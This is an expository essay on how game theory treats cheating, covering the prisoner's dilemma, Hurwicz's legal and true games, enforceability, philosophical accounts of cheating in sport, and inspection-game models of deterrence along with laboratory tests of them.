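# Cheating in Games: How Reputation and Third Parties Enforce the Rules

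## The prisoner's dilemma and what it takes for granted

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A game consists of players, the moves open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves, with higher numbers for results the player likes better. Poker and a sale between strangers both fit this description. Cheating fits it badly because it breaks a rule or agreement that ought to bind the players, while theorists usually list only the moves the rules permit and assume that nobody will make any other. Real players do cheat when it benefits them. When anything keeps them honest, it is often the prospect of a bad reputation or somebody outside the game, such as a judge or a go-between whom both sides trust.

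The prisoner's dilemma is the usual place to begin. It is a simple two-person game in which each player's best choice for themselves leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. An agreement to cooperate would help them both, but each would gain by breaking it.

### Two prisoners and a prosecutor

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with Tanya and Cinque, who have been arrested for robbing a bank and put in separate cells. Each cares much more about their own freedom than about the accomplice. A prosecutor makes both of them the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the prosecutor uses the testimony to give the other a long sentence. If both confess, both are convicted but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. A prisoner who wants to confess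 must leave a note with the jailer before the prosecutor returns the next morning.

The game is slightly older than the story about the prisoners. In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked on military strategy, had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row for pennies. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that one player earned 40 cents and the other 65, compared with nothing and 50 cents if both had always made the move that theory predicted, and 50 cents and a dollar if both had always cooperated. Their earnings were well above the prediction but well short of what they could have had.

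The Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners a few months later, when he had to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. The economist Rasmusen (2005), who wrote to Tucker in the 1980s to sort out the conflicting citations, dates Tucker's handout, "A Two-Person Dilemma", to May 1950. The name "prisoner's dilemma" seems to have first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

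In Tucker's version, according to a biography published by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, a lone confessor gains one unit, the silent partner loses two, and both go free if neither talks. Suppose each prisoner loses one unit if both confess. Adding two to every figure removes the minus signs without changing anyone's preferences, and gives the payoffs 3, 0, 2 and 1.

### The table and the argument for defecting

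Staying silent counts as cooperating with the partner, and confessing counts as defecting. One player is Row and the other Column, and Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each payoff has a conventional letter. T, the temptation, is the 3 for defecting against a cooperator. R, the reward, is the 2 for mutual cooperation. P, the punishment, is the 1 for mutual defection. S, the sucker's payoff, is the 0 for cooperating with a defector. A game with these two moves is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S.

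A *strategy* is a complete plan of what a player will do in every situation he might face. Each prisoner faces only one situation, with two possible moves, so each has two strategies and the table has 2 × 2 = 4 cells.

One strategy *dominates* another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the others do. If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row gains one point by defecting in either case, so defecting dominates cooperating, and since the table is symmetric, it does for Column too. Row's defection also lowers Column's payoff by two points, from 2 to 0 if Column cooperates and from 3 to 1 if Column defects. When both defect, each player gains one point from his own defection and loses two from the other's, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 he would have had if both had cooperated.

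A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only his own. The name comes from the mathematician John Nash, a student of Tucker's. A check of the four cells finds one equilibrium:

- From mutual cooperation, either player gains by switching to defection, since 3 is more than 2.
- In each of the two mixed cells, the player who cooperated gains by switching, since 1 is more than 0.
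- From mutual defection, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so neither will.

Nash (1951) gives a shorter argument in *Non-Cooperative Games*. No equilibrium can include a strategy that another one dominates, even if players choose at random between their moves. Defection dominates cooperation, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The same paper contains a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 10, 1, −1 and −10, which Nash presents without special emphasis as the second of six small examples.

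The argument for confessing depends only on the order of the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry shows that a player need not know the other's payoffs or trust the other to be rational. Even a prisoner who is certain that the partner will stay silent prefers the payoff of 3 from confessing to the 2 from staying silent.

The argument assumes that the payoffs include everything the players care about. Amadae (2015), in *Prisoners of Reason*, imagines several prisoners who reason differently: a commando who stays silent for honour's sake, a team member who asks what is best for the pair, and someone who would gladly stay silent if sure that the partner would too. Most game theorists, Amadae writes, accept only the reasoning that ends in confession. The usual defence is that honour belongs in the payoffs. If betraying a silent partner feels as bad as losing two points, the 3 becomes a 1,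 defection no longer dominates, and the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. Amadae objects that a promise may limit what a person is willing to do without making any outcome more pleasant, and that payoffs attached to outcomes cannot reflect how those outcomes came about. With the defence, the mathematics remains valid, but it is still unclear how many real situations have these payoffs, and an observer who knows only the prison sentences cannot tell whether a particular case does.

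### Playing more than once

In a *repeated game* the same players face the same decision again and again, and each can respond to what the other did before. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation earn each player 10 × 2 = 20 points, compared with 10 for ten rounds of mutual defection. Repetition also allows many more strategies. Over five rounds, a player who responds to the other's earlier moves must plan for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations with two choices in each, which makes more than two billion possible plans.

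Players rarely value a distant payoff as highly as an immediate one. The *discount factor*, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 2 is worth 1.8 now if it comes next round and 1.62 if it comes the round after. An endless run of 2s starting now is worth 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20. δ can be below 1 because players are impatient or because the game might stop, since a payoff with a one-in-ten risk of never arriving is worth a tenth less.

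A constant risk of stopping is very different from a known last round. Suppose both players know that round 100 is the last. Their choices in it can't affect a later round, so both defect, as they would in a single game. Round 99 then has no influence on round 100, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, shows that defection in every round is the only outcome of any Nash equilibrium in this case. Without a known last round, this reasoning cannot start, and cooperation can last if δ is high enough.

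The RAND experiment led to a dispute over this point. Flood and Dresher took their players' partial cooperation as evidence against Nash's theory, and preferred the idea that people tend to split the difference. Nash replied that a hundred rounds between the same two people make up one large game, in which a strategy is "a complete program of action". He agreed that the only exact equilibrium was to defect throughout, but noted that the pair is very nearly in equilibrium if each player cooperates until the other defects, and defects ever after. With the payoffs above, two players who follow that plan for a hundred rounds get 200 points each. Either can gain at most one point by departing from it, by defecting in the last round for 99 × 2 + 3 = 201. Few people would work back through a hundred rounds for one point. Nash also predicted quite different results if the experimenters rotated the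 partners and told nobody what the others had chosen until the end. Flood and Dresher printed his comments and kept their own interpretation. One pair of players could hardly settle the matter, but Roth notes that later experimenters have many times found the same pattern, with earnings between equilibrium and full cooperation.

Plans like Nash's depend on threats, and a threat is *credible* only if the player who made it would find it worth carrying out when the time came. Suppose Column sees Row's move before answering. If Row defects, Column gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so Column's threat to answer defection with defection is credible. If Row cooperates, Column gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so Column's promise to answer cooperation with cooperation is not credible.

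Tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and afterwards copies the other's last move, has a less obvious credibility problem. Suppose both players use it, and Row defects once before going back to copying. If Column retaliates as tit-for-tat requires, the two take turns exploiting each other, and Column gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, an average of 1.5. Column would get 2 in every round by overlooking the defection. A patient Column would therefore rather not retaliate, so the threat is not credible, as Rasmusen argues. The harsher plan that Nash described is more credible, because once both players expect permanent defection, a player gets 1 a round by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

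### What the story assumes

The prisoners can only confess or stay silent. Confessing is not cheating, since they had made no agreement and the prosecutor's terms allow it. Neither can smuggle a message to the other cell, bribe the jailer to lose a note or withdraw a confession in court, though a real prisoner might be able to do all of these. The economist Leonid Hurwicz later separated the "legal game", which has only the permitted moves, from the "true game", which has every possible move.

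Adding a single move can undo the argument for defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry includes a variant in which either player may decline to play, and both then get a payoff somewhere between P and R. If that payoff is 1.5, defecting is still best against a cooperator, but against a defector, declining brings 1.5 and defecting only 1. So defection no longer dominates, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium because either player would do better by declining. Predicting what the prisoners will do therefore requires a complete list of their possible moves.

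In the story, separate cells help keep the prisoners from coordinating. Nash's general theory instead assumes that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. Nash thought poker the most obvious application because "the accepted ethics of fair play" rule out collusion there. But two card players can still signal to each other across the table, and the mathematics describes their game correctly only if something outside the mathematics stops them. For games in which players may make agreements, Nash supposed that an umpire would enforce them, but he did not discuss why the umpire would take the trouble.

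Every number in the table also depends on the prosecutor, who is not one of the players. He must drop the charges against a lone confessor, arrange the parole he promised if both confess, and bring only the firearms charge if neither does. The prisoners take it for granted that he will. If he broke his word after collecting the notes, they would have been playing a different game. They also rely on the jailer to pass on their notes and no others.

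People like these are third parties, meaning non-players who can affect how the players play or what follows from it. Three roles matter most for cheating. A *record-keeper* stores and reports how players behaved. An *enforcer* can penalize a player who cheats. A *mediator* announces a plan, then follows it in advising the players or acting for those who ask him to. All three can make cooperation the better choice if the players have good reason to expect them to do their jobs. The following sections cover when players have such a reason, and when they can count on each other to make only the moves that the rules allow.

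## What counts as cheating

Leonid Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for the theory of how to design rules. In his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz 2007), he asked why anyone would obey them. He added the forbidden moves to the permitted ones and asked what happens to a player who makes a forbidden move.

### The legal game and the true game

Hurwicz begins by separating the rules from the players' preferences. The rules make up a *game form*, or mechanism, which consists of the strategies each player may use and an *outcome function*, which gives the physical result of every combination of strategies. In an election, the strategies are votes and the outcome is the person who takes office. Adding people's preferences about who wins turns the game form into a game. Legislators can change a game form directly, but they can change payoffs only through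 it. For Tanya and Cinque, the game form consists of silence, confession and the sentences the prosecutor announced, and the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 show how much they like each sentence.

The true game adds the illegal strategies. Because these also have consequences, the true game has its own outcome function, which gives the actual result of each move. The legal game inside it is the one the designer wants people to play. A player cheats by choosing a strategy that is in the true game but not in the legal game, as Cinque would by bribing the jailer.

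Some economists hold that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself, since no player gains by deviating on his own. Hurwicz disagrees for two reasons. First, the definition compares a player's strategy only with his other legal strategies, and he may well have a better illegal one. Second, it uses the payoffs specified in the rules, which assumes that somebody will gather the necessary information, collect the money and deliver the promised result. Players may cheat even if the payoffs are delivered, or play legally and not receive them, and each failure changes the prisoner's dilemma in a different way.

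### A fine that a player can refuse to pay

Suppose a law fines defectors F points, payable to the state. A defector now gets 3 − F against a cooperator and 1 − F against another defector, while a cooperator still gets 2 and 0 against the same opponents. If F is above 1, cooperating is better in both cases, so it dominates and the dilemma disappears, at least among the legal moves. The table gives Row's payoffs for a fine of 1.5, with the illegal move in the last line.

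| Row's move | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect and pay the fine** | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| **Defect and refuse to pay** | 3 | 1 |

The last line has the same payoffs as defecting had before the fine, and it beats both legal moves whatever Column does. The only equilibrium of the true game is for both players to defect and refuse, which gives them 1 each. Raising the fine to 100 points would not help, because a player who refuses would not pay that either.

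The law needs a further penalty that a refuser cannot escape, such as a bailiff who seizes his property. If the seizure takes G points from him, refusing brings 3 − G or 1 − G. Under Hurwicz's strong formulation of successful enforcement, every player has, for each illegal strategy, a legal one that dominates it. The bailiff achieves this if G is more than 1. The weak formulation requires only that a player be no worse off by staying within the law. It holds even when G is 1, but then refusing and cooperating bring the same payoffs, so a player has no selfish reason to prefer either.

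Hurwicz suspects that both formulations are too strong, because someone who normally obeys the law may see no advantage in it when everybody else is breaking it. He recommends a "somewhat weaker" concept but does not define it. Roger Myerson, who shared the prize with him, does so in *Fundamental theory of institutions* (2009). Under his definition, a legal game is enforceable if every illegal strategy does worse than some legal one whenever all the other players keep to legal strategies. The definition sets no condition for cases where the others cheat. Game theorists call such a set of strategies a *curb set*, short for "closed under rational behavior", since a player who expects the others to stay inside it has no reason to step outside.

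Myerson's test and Hurwicz's tests give different results if there is only one bailiff, who can take 2 points from a single refuser but cannot pursue two at once. A lone refuser gets 3 − 2 = 1 against a cooperator, instead of the 2 he would get by cooperating. Against a player who defects and pays, he gets 1 − 2 = −1 instead of 0. Refusing leaves him worse off in both cases, so the law passes Myerson's test. But if both players refuse, each keeps his 1 point, and either would drop to 0 by cooperating instead, so the law fails both of Hurwicz's tests. The true game has two equilibria, one in which both cooperate and one in which both refuse, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect each other to do.

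Trockel and Haake (2017), in *Thoughts on Social Design*, object to the weaker definition. They argue that a mechanism is meant to restrict what people do, and that a designer who tolerates lawbreaking whenever others break the law has given up on that purpose. Their example of this failure is a group that settles on an illegal equilibrium because its members like it better. The objection has little force against the single bailiff, since both players prefer the lawful equilibrium, with 2 points each, to the lawless one. It is much stronger against a tax that everyone would rather not pay. If the tax office can pursue one evader but not a thousand, a thousand evaders may all be better off than if they had paid, yet Myerson's definition still classes the tax as enforceable. Trockel and Haake want everyone to be confident that each single offender will be punished, which is close to Hurwicz's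 strong formulation. Few tax offices could meet that standard, because it requires them to cope with everybody cheating at once.

Trockel and Haake also doubt that a designer can always sort each person's moves into legal and illegal ones beforehand. They imagine a committee that needs half its members present to make a difficult decision. Any one member may stay away, but if more than half do, they have together done something illegal, even though no single absence was illegal. Their later paper, *Socio-legal systems and implementation of the Nash solution in Debreu-Hurwicz equilibrium* (2021), combines Hurwicz's true game with a model by the economist Gerard Debreu in which each person's available choices depend on what the others do.

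### A prosecutor who may break his word

The fine failed because a player could make an illegal move. The promised outcomes can also fail to occur when every player moves legally. Suppose the prosecutor keeps his promise of leniency with probability q and otherwise gives a confessor the full sentence, worth 0. We also assume that he still brings only the firearms charge if both prisoners stay silent. Each prisoner's average payoffs are then as follows.

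| | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 2 | 0 |
| **Confess** | 3q | q |

With q = 1 this is the original dilemma. When q is below 2/3, 3q is less than 2, so a prisoner whose partner stays silent does better to stay silent too, and mutual silence becomes an equilibrium. Mutual confession remains an equilibrium as long as q is above 0, because a prisoner whose partner confesses gets q by confessing and nothing by staying silent. Neither move dominates, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and each prisoner must guess what the other will do. If q is 1/2, a prisoner who confesses gets 1.5 if the partner stays silent and 0.5 if the partner confesses, so silence is better only for a prisoner who thinks the partner is more likely than not to stay silent.

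The prisoners are better off with a prosecutor they can't trust. If they are sure he will keep his word, both confess and get a payoff of 1 each, but if they doubt it enough, they have a chance of getting 2 each. A prosecutor who wants confessions therefore needs a reputation for keeping promises, or a court that will make him keep them.

American prosecutors are subject to such a court. In *Santobello v. New York* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor must honour a promise that induced a defendant to plead guilty. The rule protects defendants, and it also makes the prosecutor's offer more tempting by raising q, though not to 1. *Specific Performance of 'Unfulfillable' Plea Bargains* (Gasner, 1980) discusses promises that the prosecutor had no authority to make, and concludes that *Santobello* left the lower courts to develop a law of remedies. The US Department of Justice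 has argued that prosecutors may withdraw an offer if the defendant has neither pleaded guilty nor otherwise relied on it to his detriment.

Defendants may also be unsure whom a promise binds. In 2007 federal prosecutors in southern Florida agreed with Jeffrey Epstein that "the United States" would not charge his potential co-conspirators. Prosecutors in New York later charged and convicted his associate Ghislaine Maxwell, and an appeals court held that the agreement bound only the office that made it. *SCOTUS Denies Ghislaine Maxwell’s Cert Petition* (2025) reports that her lawyers cited four other federal appeals courts that read such wording as binding the whole government unless the agreement expressly limits it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

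It would be odd to say that a prosecutor who breaks his word has cheated at the prisoners' game, since he was not playing it. The philosopher MacRae (2024), writing about sport, argues that referees and other officials can be corrupt but cannot cheat, while competitors can do both. The prosecutor is like a referee here. In Hurwicz's framework, a theorist can either treat the prosecutor's unreliability as part of the true outcome function, as the table does, or make him a player with his own strategies and payoffs. The second choice raises the question in the title of Hurwicz's lecture.

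### Defecting, lying and using a loophole

Hurwicz's framework is useful only once someone has specified which strategies are illegal. This is often hard because several other kinds of behaviour closely resemble cheating.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the move closest to cheating. If the prisoners, Tanya and Cinque, had sworn before the robbery to keep silent, a confession would break their agreement, but the payoffs would be the same as without one. A table of payoffs therefore can't show whether a move is cheating. Unspoken agreements are harder to judge. Suppose two players cooperate for fifty rounds without exchanging a word, and then one defects. He promised nothing, but he let the other player rely on him, and the other may reasonably feel cheated.

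Lying and cheating overlap but are not the same. Bluffing in poker misleads the other players but is allowed, while a player who openly refuses to pay a fine breaks the rules without deceiving anyone. A case from Hurwicz's own subject is harder to classify. A town might ask its residents how much a new park is worth to them and charge each according to the answer. The economist Paul Samuelson pointed out in the 1950s that people gain by understating their interest under such a scheme. Economists who model it treat any answer, true or false, as a permitted strategy, so in their game understating is a lie but doesn't break a rule. If the town's form requires an honest answer, understating does break a rule, though no official could prove it. In 1977 Theodore Groves and John Ledyard designed an alternative which, in its simplest version, only asks each participant for a number within certain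 limits. Since it doesn't ask what the park is worth, no number can be a lie. Whether a resident cheats by writing a particular figure therefore depends on the form's instructions.

A player who uses a loophole follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. Sports have written rules, and an athlete who takes a banned drug breaks one of them. It is harder to say what counts as cheating in video games because, as *Solving the Puzzle of Cheating in Video Games* (2025) points out, their rules are mostly hidden in code. A programmer's mistake might let a character walk through a wall, which the programmer never intended. If the code is the rule book, walking through the wall is legal, and so is anything else the machine will do. The same essay discusses another definition, that cheating is breaking a covenant with the other players, which works better. Someone who plays alone with a Game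 Genie, an early device for altering how a game ran, wrongs no other players. If he secretly uses it in a contest for the fastest time, he wrongs everyone who entered on the understanding that nobody would.

### Whether a cheat is still playing

The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in 1967 that cheats cannot win, because winning a game requires playing it, and playing it requires obeying its rules. Suits called this the logical incompatibility thesis. In Hurwicz's terms, Suits counts only the legal game as the game, and the cheat has left it.

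Critics found the thesis hard to reconcile with how sport is played. Many baseball fans believed that the pitcher Gaylord Perry threw a spitball, which the rules forbid. Craig Lehman asked in 1981 whether anyone seriously wanted to say that no baseball game took place whenever Perry pitched. The problem extends beyond Perry, since Rogers Hornsby, a star of an earlier generation, claimed there was cheating in all 2,259 major-league games he played. Oliver Leaman, also in 1981, observed that a cheat keeps to most of the rules, because he wants an advantage in the game and would lose it if the game broke down.

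MacRae (2023), in *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports*, agrees with the critics' conclusion but not their reason for it. Obeying most of the rules doesn't excuse a cheat, just as a bank robber isn't excused because most of what he did in the bank was lawful. MacRae relies instead on a distinction from law, where a court disregards an invalid will but punishes a person who forges one. In chess, a wrongly moved knight is void like the invalid will, because the rules specify exactly which moves exist. Sports instead penalise fouls. If a hockey player grabs an opponent he can't keep up with, the penalty is meant to restore what the opponent lost. The foul is illegitimate but still part of the match. It can become cheating when the player deliberately escapes detection and punishment. Referees are fallible, so some players escape, and some of them win. MacRae therefore thinks the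 saying that cheats never win is true only as praise for honest players.

This seems right about sport, and it also fits the fine. The player who defects and pays is like the hockey player who serves his penalty, and the one who dodges payment is the cheat. This view is less convincing about chess. A player who secretly takes his moves from a computer is cheating, but all his moves are valid, so there is nothing on the board to declare void. If nobody catches him, the result stands and he collects the prize.

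Anyone trying to predict behaviour can mostly set Suits's thesis aside, because the true game includes the prize whether or not its holder counts as the winner. The thesis matters, though, to a player who wants the victory more than the prize. If Suits is right, cheating can't give him what he wants, so he has a reason to be honest even without a referee.

### Rules and equilibria

A player can break a rule only if there is one, and theorists disagree about what it takes for a rule to exist. Some, following the economist Douglass North, identify institutions such as property and marriage with rules, while others identify them with equilibria. Hindriks and Guala (2014) try to unite the two views in *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*.

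Written rules alone don't determine what counts as cheating, because people ignore some of them. A French law of 1799 forbade women to wear trousers, and it was still on the books in 2010, when ten ministers proposed to repeal it. Similarly, many American drivers go up to 75 miles an hour where the official limit is 65. If the police rarely fine people for going slightly over the limit but reliably fine those above 75, drivers have a reason to stay below that speed and the police have a reason to leave them alone. The effective limit is then about 75, and a driver doing 70 is within it despite breaking the written rule.

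Equilibria alone are not enough either. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium, but Hindriks and Guala deny that it is an institution, because each player can defect without considering the other, and an institution has to solve a coordination problem. Their example is a piece of land that two people could use. If both use it, they fight and get 0, and if both leave it alone, they get 1 each. If they let whoever arrived first use it, and each arrives first half the time, they average 1.5. Some animals do this too. A male speckled wood butterfly that occupies a patch of sunlight nearly always drives off an intruder. Unlike butterflies, people can state their convention and replace it with another. Hindriks and Guala conclude that institutions are rules in equilibrium, meaning rules that people can state and that each person has reason to follow as long as the others do.

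Cheating seems to require both a rule and someone relying on others to keep it. An intruding butterfly that wins a sunspot has not cheated, because butterflies have no rule to break. A Frenchwoman who wore trousers in 2009 broke a law but did not cheat, because nobody was relying on her to keep it. A player who defects after fifty rounds of silent cooperation is closer to cheating than the lack of a spoken agreement suggests, provided that both players could have stated the pattern and each had reason to keep to it.

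Games in the ordinary sense do not quite fit this account. Either player in a chess match could grab the other's king, and Myerson supposes that what stops them is the damage to their reputation in "the larger game of life". He rejects the view that chess is an equilibrium of that larger game, because an equilibrium would specify how each player plays the match, and the rules of chess do not. The rules define a set of strategies, and people have reason to stay within that set as long as they expect others to.

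The same true game may contain many such sets. Myerson's example is a constitution, which is written on parchment in a museum but governs a whole country. Anyone could write a rival constitution on a bigger piece of parchment and act on it. Other people would punish him for treason, but only because they expect each other to follow the old one. If enough people came to expect each other to follow the new one, they would treat those who still enforced the old one as traitors.

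## When cheating pays: detection, penalties and inspection

The bailiff who collected unpaid fines always found a lone refuser. Real inspectors miss some cheats, so a player who is tempted must weigh a certain gain against a penalty that may never come. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of crime on this comparison. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that offenders weigh costs and benefits much as other people do. Suppose that cheating gains a player g, that the penalty is F, and that an inspector catches him with probability p. If he cares only about his own payoff and is indifferent to risk, he cheats when

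g > p × F.

A player who breaks an agreement to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1. If a cheat is caught with probability p, fined 4 and cannot refuse to pay, the gain from cheating exceeds the expected fine as long as p is below 1/4.

Deterrence here depends only on the product of p, the probability of being caught, and F, the fine. An inspector who catches 30% of cheats and fines them 4 imposes an average penalty of 1.2, and so does one who catches 3% and fines them 40. Catching people is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so the theory implies that it is best to use few inspectors and heavy fines. But people who dislike risk are deterred more by the rare, heavy fine, and people who enjoy risk are deterred more by the frequent, light one. Becker inferred that if offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size, they must enjoy risk.

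### An inspector who also chooses

Becker's condition treats p as fixed, but an inspector decides how often to check, and checking takes time or money. In the *inspection game*, the inspector and the player choose at the same time. Suppose that a check lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and always reveals a cheat in time to prevent any harm, while a missed cheat lowers it by 5. The fine goes to the state. The table gives the player's payoff first, counting honesty as 0.

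| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is honest** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player cheats** | −3, −1 | 1, −5 |

No cell is a Nash equilibrium. If the inspector checks, the player prefers to be honest. If the player is honest, the inspector prefers to save the cost of checking. If the inspector doesn't check, the player prefers to cheat, and if the player cheats, the inspector prefers to check. The only equilibrium is *mixed*, meaning that both choose at random.

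Let q be the probability of a check. Cheating brings the player 1 − 4q on average, which equals the 0 he gets from honesty when q is 1/4. At any lower rate he would always cheat, and at any higher rate he never would. The inspector loses 1 by checking and, on average, 5 times the probability of cheating by not checking. These losses are equal when the player cheats with probability 1/5. So in equilibrium the player cheats one time in five and the inspector checks one time in four. In a large population, the 1/5 can also be the share of people who cheat.

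Each probability depends on the other side's payoffs, which leads to some odd results when the payoffs change.

| Change to the game | Player cheats | Inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| **Fine rises from 4 to 8** | 1/5 | 1/8 |
| **Honest players get a bonus of 0.5** | 1/5 | 1/8 |
| **A check costs 0.5 instead of 1** | 1/10 | 1/4 |

Doubling the fine halves inspection, leaves cheating unchanged and saves the inspector nothing. With a fine of 4, he spends 0.25 on checks and loses 0.75 to cheating he misses. With a fine of 8, he spends 0.125 and loses 0.875, so his total cost is 1 in both cases.

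### Tsebelis and the Robinson Crusoe fallacy

The political scientist George Tsebelis used this result to criticise the standard view of deterrence. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis 1989) compares a person deciding whether to go out without an umbrella with a driver deciding whether to speed. The chance of rain doesn't depend on how many people go out, but the chance of meeting a patrol depends on how many people speed, because the police prefer to be elsewhere when everyone obeys the limit. Tsebelis called treating the police like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone until he found a footprint. He included Becker's essay among the leading accounts of the approach he was criticising.

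In Tsebelis's model, heavier penalties reduce speeding at first. The police notice and patrol less, drivers notice that, and speeding returns to its old level. The same happens if the government makes obeying the law more attractive through welfare payments, as with the bonus in the table. Tsebelis concluded that anyone who wants less crime should change the payoffs of the police. He extended the argument to regulated industries, economic sanctions between countries, and organisations. In organisations, managers might raise penalties so that they can monitor less, but their subordinates would break as many rules as before.

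Tsebelis argued that the frequencies of speeding and patrolling tend towards the equilibrium even if drivers just do whatever worked out better last time. He was replying to the objection that a single driver has no influence on the police and doesn't think strategically about them.

Tsebelis's evidence was weaker than his logic. As indirect support, he cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences in which the criminologist Daniel Nagin found the research too poor to confirm or measure a deterrent effect. But poor research is as compatible with penalties having a moderate effect as with their having none.

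### Replies, and the value of commitment

Tsebelis's argument drew many replies. In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), *Crime and Punishment*, William Bianco objected that police and public meet repeatedly, and Peter Ordeshook objected that a two-player game leaves too much out. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, thought that Tsebelis's criticism of decision theory had survived the commentaries, and examined when a player's own payoffs do affect his behaviour. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reached his original result in a model where each side is unsure of the other's payoffs and in another with many possible strategies.

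Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that the result holds only under quite special conditions. The change in payoffs must be small enough. If the fine in the inspection game falls from 4 to 3, the player still cheats one time in five. If it falls to 0.5, he always cheats, because the fine is smaller than his gain even when he is certain to be caught.

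The inspector must also have separate options, such as checking and not checking. Suppose instead that he can set any checking rate x, at a total cost of 2x². Extra checking then costs him 4x per unit, which rises with x, and saves him 5 times the cheating rate. With a fine of 4, the equilibrium is as before, with x = 1/4 and cheating at 4x ÷ 5 = 1/5. With a fine of 8, the player is indifferent between cheating and not cheating when x = 1/8. Extra checking then costs only 1/2 per unit, so the inspector would do more of it unless cheating had fallen to 1/10. Doubling the fine now halves cheating as well as inspection.

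Their most damaging objection concerns who moves first. Suppose the inspector commits in advance to checking 26% of the time, and the player knows it. Cheating brings 1 − 4 × 0.26 = −0.04 on average, so the player is always honest. The inspector loses 0.26 to checks and nothing to cheating, compared with a total loss of 1 in the mixed equilibrium. If he checks just over a quarter of the time, he can reduce his loss to about 0.25. Heavy fines also become useful again, because a fine of 8 lets him deter all cheating for a loss of about 0.125.

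Tsebelis considered a police force that moves first and claimed that the equilibrium would be the same. He argued that if the police patrol above the equilibrium rate, the public stops offending and the police then want to patrol less. They will want to, so an announcement alone is not enough. When every player is honest, each check wastes money and the inspector is tempted to skip it. Commitment requires something that prevents him from skipping checks, such as a contract that fixes their number.

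A fixed budget can have a similar effect. If an inspector can afford to check 15% of the time and always does so, the average penalty for cheating is 0.6 with a fine of 4, so everyone cheats, and 1.2 with a fine of 8, so nobody does. Becker's reasoning therefore applies to inspectors whose checking rate does not respond to cheating, and Tsebelis's to those who adjust it freely. Most police forces fall in between, because politicians fix their budgets for a year but commanders can move patrols every day.

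Committing to a checking rate is harder when an authority delegates the checking and sees only how many offenders its agent catches. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* presents an economic model of this situation. An inspector who checks 10% of people when half of them cheat catches five in a hundred, and so does one who checks 50% when a tenth cheat. The authority cannot tell these two cases apart, and in the model it can get the agent to carry out only the lowest checking rate that fits the number caught. Heavier expected punishment can then reduce deterrence, because it lowers the highest checking rate that the authority can induce. Any gain from commitment therefore depends on whether inspectors do their job.

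### The inspection game in the laboratory

The sociologist Heiko Rauhut tested the theory at the University of Leipzig. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes an experiment in which 196 subjects first earned money in a quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half inspectors, and they kept these roles for 30 rounds. In every round the computer put two potential thieves and two inspectors into an anonymous group. Each potential thief could take money from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to find out whether one of them had stolen, and earned 10 if so.

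Thieves caught by an inspector lost 6 points in one half of the experiment and 25 in the other. Some sessions began with the low fine and some with the high one, to separate the effect of the fine from the effect of practice. In equilibrium, subjects should steal 50% of the time (5/10) under either fine. Inspectors should check 83% of the time (5/6) under the low fine and 20% (5/25) under the high one. The table compares these predictions with the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

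| | Predicted | Low fine first | High fine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Theft, fine of 6** | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| **Theft, fine of 25** | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| **Inspection, fine of 6** | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| **Inspection, fine of 25** | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Rauhut (2006), in *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game*, estimated that a higher fine reduced theft by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15. Tsebelis's model was right that inspectors relax when fines rise, but it predicts a 63-point drop in inspection and no change in theft.

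Becker's condition describes these subjects no better. In the sessions that began with the low fine, inspectors later checked 31–40% of the time under the high one, so the average penalty for theft was 8 to 10 points, against a gain of 5. Nobody who knew this and cared only about money should have stolen, yet subjects stole at least a third of the time. Under the low fine, the average penalty was below 4, so theft always paid, but subjects chose not to steal 28–46% of the time.

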